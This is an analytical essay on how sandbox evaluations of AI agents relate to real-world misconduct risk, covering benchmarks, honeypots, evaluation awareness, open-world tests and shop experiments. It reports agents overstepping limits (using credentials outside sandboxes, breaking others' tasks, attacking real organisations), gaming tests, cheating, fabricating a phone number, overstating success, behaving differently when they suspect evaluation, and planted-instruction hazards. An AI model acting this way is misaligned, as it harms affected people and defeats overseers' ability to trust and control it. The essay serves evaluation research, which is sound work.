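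The main fault of measuring distance from a baseline is that it treats wanted and unwanted changes alike. Where there is a request, counting only unauthorised changes can correct this. Suppose the villagers had asked the wanderer to clear the ten plots it destroyed, to make way for a road. Its distance from the inaction baseline would still be 10, but its count of unauthorised changes would be 0. The builder, which damaged one plot without permission, would score 1 on both measures. Ranking the two agents by unauthorised changes therefore depends on knowing what the villagers asked for, which the state of the crops doesn't show.

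Judging damage by authorisation has faults too. A count of violations gives a stray comment on a ticket the same weight as a deleted database, whereas a distance measure is at least meant to reflect the size of the change. One person's permission may also fail to cover other people the action affects. When Xie and colleagues told agents that they could stop other processes, the user had authorised the interference, but the owner of the existing task had not agreed to it.

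The check on the existing task is the part of ClashBench that would transfer best to a world without goals, because it doesn't depend on what anyone asked the agent to do. An evaluator could fill an open-ended sandbox with other people's work, such as tended fields, running programs and booked rooms, leave the agent alone there, and then test whether that work still functions. This would miss damage to anything the evaluator hadn't thought to include, so it would make sense to also compare the world with copies in which the agent never acted. The comparison would show what changed, and a record of who owned what would help to distinguish damage from harmless changes.

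## What do sandbox results show and hide about risk in the real world?

Comparing a sandbox with copies in which the agent never acted can show what the agent changed in the sandbox, but not what it would do in a real office. A sandbox result can show that a behaviour is possible and how particular conditions change its rate. On its own, it can't show how often the behaviour will happen in real use, because the evaluator chose the situations the agent faced.

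### From a rate in a test to a rate in use

An agent's overall rate of misconduct depends on how often it meets each kind of situation as well as on what it does there:

rate in use = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + f₃m₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the share of real jobs that involve situation i, and mᵢ is the share of those jobs in which the agent misbehaves. We can estimate some of the m values in a sandbox, but the f values have to come from records of real work.

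In CLASHBENCH, agents finished their own task but broke someone else's in 44.5% of runs. Every run contained a conflict over a resource, so the benchmark doesn't show how common such conflicts are in real jobs. Assuming agents handle real conflicts the same way, they would do this damage in about one job in 2,250 if conflicts occur in one job in 1,000, and in about one job in 45 if conflicts occur in one job in 20.

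Sandbox results can be useful even to a company that doesn't know how often its own agents would overstep. In one set of tests, stating in the prompt what Claude Code could touch kept it from overstepping, and a company can add a similar passage to its own prompts.

Some developers publish rates from real use, but these can be hard to compare with sandbox rates, because a tiny rate per completion (one reply from the model) and a rate of a few percent per run could describe the same behaviour. In a document on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A long run can contain hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and every completion carried the same independent risk, a run of 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such action. The real chance is probably lower, since bad actions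 are likely to cluster in a few runs.

### Tools and incentives that invite misconduct

Evaluators often design a sandbox to give agents an obvious chance to break a rule, as Emergence World did with its arson tool. This kind of test is called a honeypot. It measures what an agent does when tempted, so a high rate of rule-breaking is weak evidence of how the agent behaves without that temptation.

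Testers can also create temptation by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, once ran a cybersecurity test that a faulty set-up had made impossible to solve, and the model persistently tried to cheat. Because the model had no honest way to succeed, the run is a poor guide to how it would behave on ordinary jobs. It is still a fair guide to behavior on impossible jobs, which people also give agents by mistake.

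Sandbox results depend on the model as well as the design of the test. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). All three had the same opportunity, so the twelvefold gap must come from the models. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better conduct. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic warns that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

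### Few runs and short horizons

If an agent misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves in 26% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance that ten runs will all be clean, so ten clean runs are weak evidence against a rate of one in four. At 95% confidence, a hundred clean runs rule out rates above about 3%, while ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A rate that low could still matter for an agent with millions of users.

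Small samples also make positive counts imprecise. Several agents got out of their test environments in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even on exactly the same test.

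Short runs miss problems that take time to appear. A one-week test of the Claude society in Emergence World would have ended before the first flagged deception. Risk also builds up even if the agent never changes. An agent with a 1% chance of serious misconduct each day has a 26% chance of at least one case in 30 days, but an evaluator who watched for a single day would probably see none.

### Worlds that don't cooperate

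Most sandboxes contain only what the task needs. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested what happens when other people and faulty services get in the way. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, and added up to four hazards to each, keeping the correct final result the same:

- *Authority.* Somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a friend emails to say that a different one would be better.
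- *Injection.* Text planted in a record tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated.
- *Boundary.* A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- *Fault.* An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

With all four hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models fell furthest, which is true in percentage points. Relative to its starting pass rate, however, Fable 5.1 fell by about 42%, less than the 55% drop in the average.

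The hazard that hurt the stronger models most was a suggestion from a friend. It made them fail 55% of the tasks they had passed in the clean version, more than planted instructions or failed actions did. Extra attempts did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks on one try, but only 44% of the tasks with all four hazards, even with four tries at each. The share of runs flagged for overstating the agent's success also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%.

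A world with all four hazards is as artificial as a world with none, since most emails aren't attempts to change someone's password. Lia and Dipta call the score in the clean world a ceiling on real-world performance. That seems right, but the lower score with all four hazards isn't an estimate of ordinary performance either.

Nobody has to interfere for a score to drop. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, had a model study successful runs of command-line tasks and identify what each run took for granted, such as permission to write files in a certain folder. Their software then changed that one thing without telling the agent, and kept the new version only if the old solution failed and another one worked. These are some of the success rates on one of their three task sets:

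| Model | Original tasks | One assumption changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Average of all seven models | 84.1% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini dropped from second place to fourth, and the other three models in the table became almost impossible to tell apart. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because it designed the changes and had to solve each new version at least once before it was added to the set.

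The agents recovered a substantial part of the loss when Singh and colleagues told them what had changed. Missing the evidence was only part of the problem, because weaker agents often encountered signs of the change and then repeated the approach that had just failed.

Both studies mainly measure ability, and less ability can mean less risk. An agent that can't cope with a read-only folder may also fail at something harmful. But the authority hazard leads agents to do things the user never wanted, so a test without other people can make an agent look safer than it is. Other people can also stop an agent or undo what it did. A colleague might notice a cancelled meeting within minutes and restore it, but few sandboxes include such a colleague.

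### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is the hardest of these problems to fix by adding detail to the sandbox. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's pre-release tests of models. ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

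Models from more than one company can detect tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at this with each generation, which makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*). Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

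A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often results were distorted. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 provide a more relevant figure. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

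Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it recognizes that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but said so more often (11%).

The usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being checked. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a system capable of deceiving people could look harmless in evaluations and act differently once in use. Some experiments support this concern. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour.

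A small experiment a year later found the same pattern in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a honeypot task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark for measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs with the line, compared with 34% without it. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 53% of runs with it and 57% without. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

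Agents can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would have respected in real use.

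Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. In peralice's experiment, a single line about a benchmark had a large effect on Fable 5.2, but that line also included the fact that the benchmark measured behaviour. The two findings are consistent if the results depend on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Evaluators would then need to record that guess as well as any suspicion of a test.

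Improvements in sandbox results are hard to interpret, including the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. These models may have learned to behave, or to recognise honeypots. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation applies to the models that followed Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

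One way to deal with models that suspect they are being tested is to make the tests more convincing. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, but more convincing sandboxes will probably work only until the next generation of models learns to recognise them. Another way is to intervene in the model itself. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have enough access to a model's internal workings to detect suspicion that the model doesn't mention and to adjust it during a test. Evaluators could then directly compare the same model on the same task with and without the suspicion.

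### One long task in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues think it is increasingly futile to hide a test from the best models. They propose open-world evaluation as an alternative, in which an agent does a long task in a real setting and evaluators read a few runs closely instead of relying on an average score. They have set up a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly.

In the first test, researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had a virtual Mac, an email account and a developer account. The researchers told it that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help. Telling the agent this matters less in a test of ability than in a test of honesty, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

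The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple's approval. The run cost about $1,000, of which development and submission accounted for only $25. Most of the rest was spent checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent changed how it checked, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

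The agent lost track of login details it had already received, so a person had to step in, and it gave Apple a made-up phone number. Apple approved the app anyway. Someone designing a sandbox with a simulated reviewer would have had to guess whether a false number would pass review, and even a careful designer might have guessed wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues found the false number only when they later reviewed the logs. They suspect that telling the agent it was being evaluated may have led it to invent the number to avoid asking for help. If so, telling it about the test replaced one distortion with another.

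They recommend that evaluators publish their logs and decide beforehand what help the agent may receive. Both recommendations matter for the app result, where people intervened five times but four of those interventions concerned Apple's own requirements or faults in the set-up. An outsider who knew only the total would think the agent much less independent than it was. They also recommend practice runs and a second agent that watches for errors as they happen, because the made-up number had reached Apple before anyone read about it.

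Logs are just as useful for ordinary benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of them. They found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and that others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. But such inspection is never complete, because the log of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

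The main weakness of open-world evaluation is that it uses so few runs. One published app shows that an agent can do the job, but not how often it would succeed. Luck could easily affect the result more than the choice of model does, so Kapoor and colleagues advise against using such evaluations to compare agents. Repeating an evaluation later doesn't solve the problem, because the internet will have changed and may contain an account of the first attempt.

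Judging the result can also take an expert. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how a check for working code could mislead when the aim is sound research.

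### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop is one of the few jobs that agents have done both in a well-known simulation, Vending-Bench, and in the real world. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

The lies and refused refunds that Andon Labs found in the simulated business mostly protected the bank balance. But Claudius, which ran a real shop, lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts, according to Kapoor and colleagues. A later phase with newer models was advertised as profitable every week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving everything away.

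So an evaluator who had watched only the simulation might have prepared for a shopkeeper that cheats its customers, when the problem in the real office shop was that customers could take advantage of the agent. The comparison is imperfect because the first office agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the lies in the simulation came from models released much later. A proper test of whether behavior in the simulation carries over to the real world would run the same model in the same harness in both shops at the same time.

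The customers are a likely reason for the difference. A simulated customer follows an assigned role, while a real office worker with time to spare can keep inventing reasons for a discount. This is close to Lia and Dipta's authority hazard.

A real shop may not be typical, though. Claudius served employees of an AI company, and the journalists were there to find its weaknesses. Their success shows that the agent was easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary shop would lose. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it hires human staff and chooses what to sell. That adds employees, passers-by and a much longer time horizon, but one shop can't show how typical its results are.

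### Early warning or role-play?

Researchers disagree about what misconduct in a sandbox is evidence of. Some treat it as an early warning. They think an agent that cheats when little is at stake has a habit that could do serious harm elsewhere, and that it is better to discover this in a sandbox. Others think the agent is playing a part or responding sensibly to a strange situation that the evaluator created.

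Emergence World provides some of the best evidence for the role-play reading. Its description of the arson tool read like a stage direction, which gave agents good reason to think they were in a story. Evaluators have also misinformed agents about what was real. Anthropic reports four incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. A scan of other transcripts found nothing else as severe.

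*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the role-play reading more directly by recreating UK AISI's incident in simulation and studying the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

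A defender of the role-play reading could reply that the direct question draws the model's attention to the harm, so the answer may not reflect what guided the model during the task. That is a fair point about what the model believed, but an agent that harms real people because it has carelessly decided they are simulated is still dangerous, even if it would never knowingly harm anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

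The explanation that the agent was only role-playing seems convincing where the sandbox supplied the idea, as with arson. It seems much weaker where the agent came up with the misconduct itself and had to persuade itself that nobody would get hurt. Even then, misconduct in a sandbox is a warning that doesn't predict how often it will happen in real use. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied did better in real use than in tests, so the misconduct rates from some safety tests may be too high. But their comparison needs real situations that resemble the test, so it is presumably least informative about rare, severe misconduct, for which there are few real cases.

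The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring live data. Sandbox results can help people decide what to look for in that data. For instance, a company that has seen the CLASHBENCH results could search its own logs for jobs in which an agent found a resource in use, count them, and check what the agent did next.
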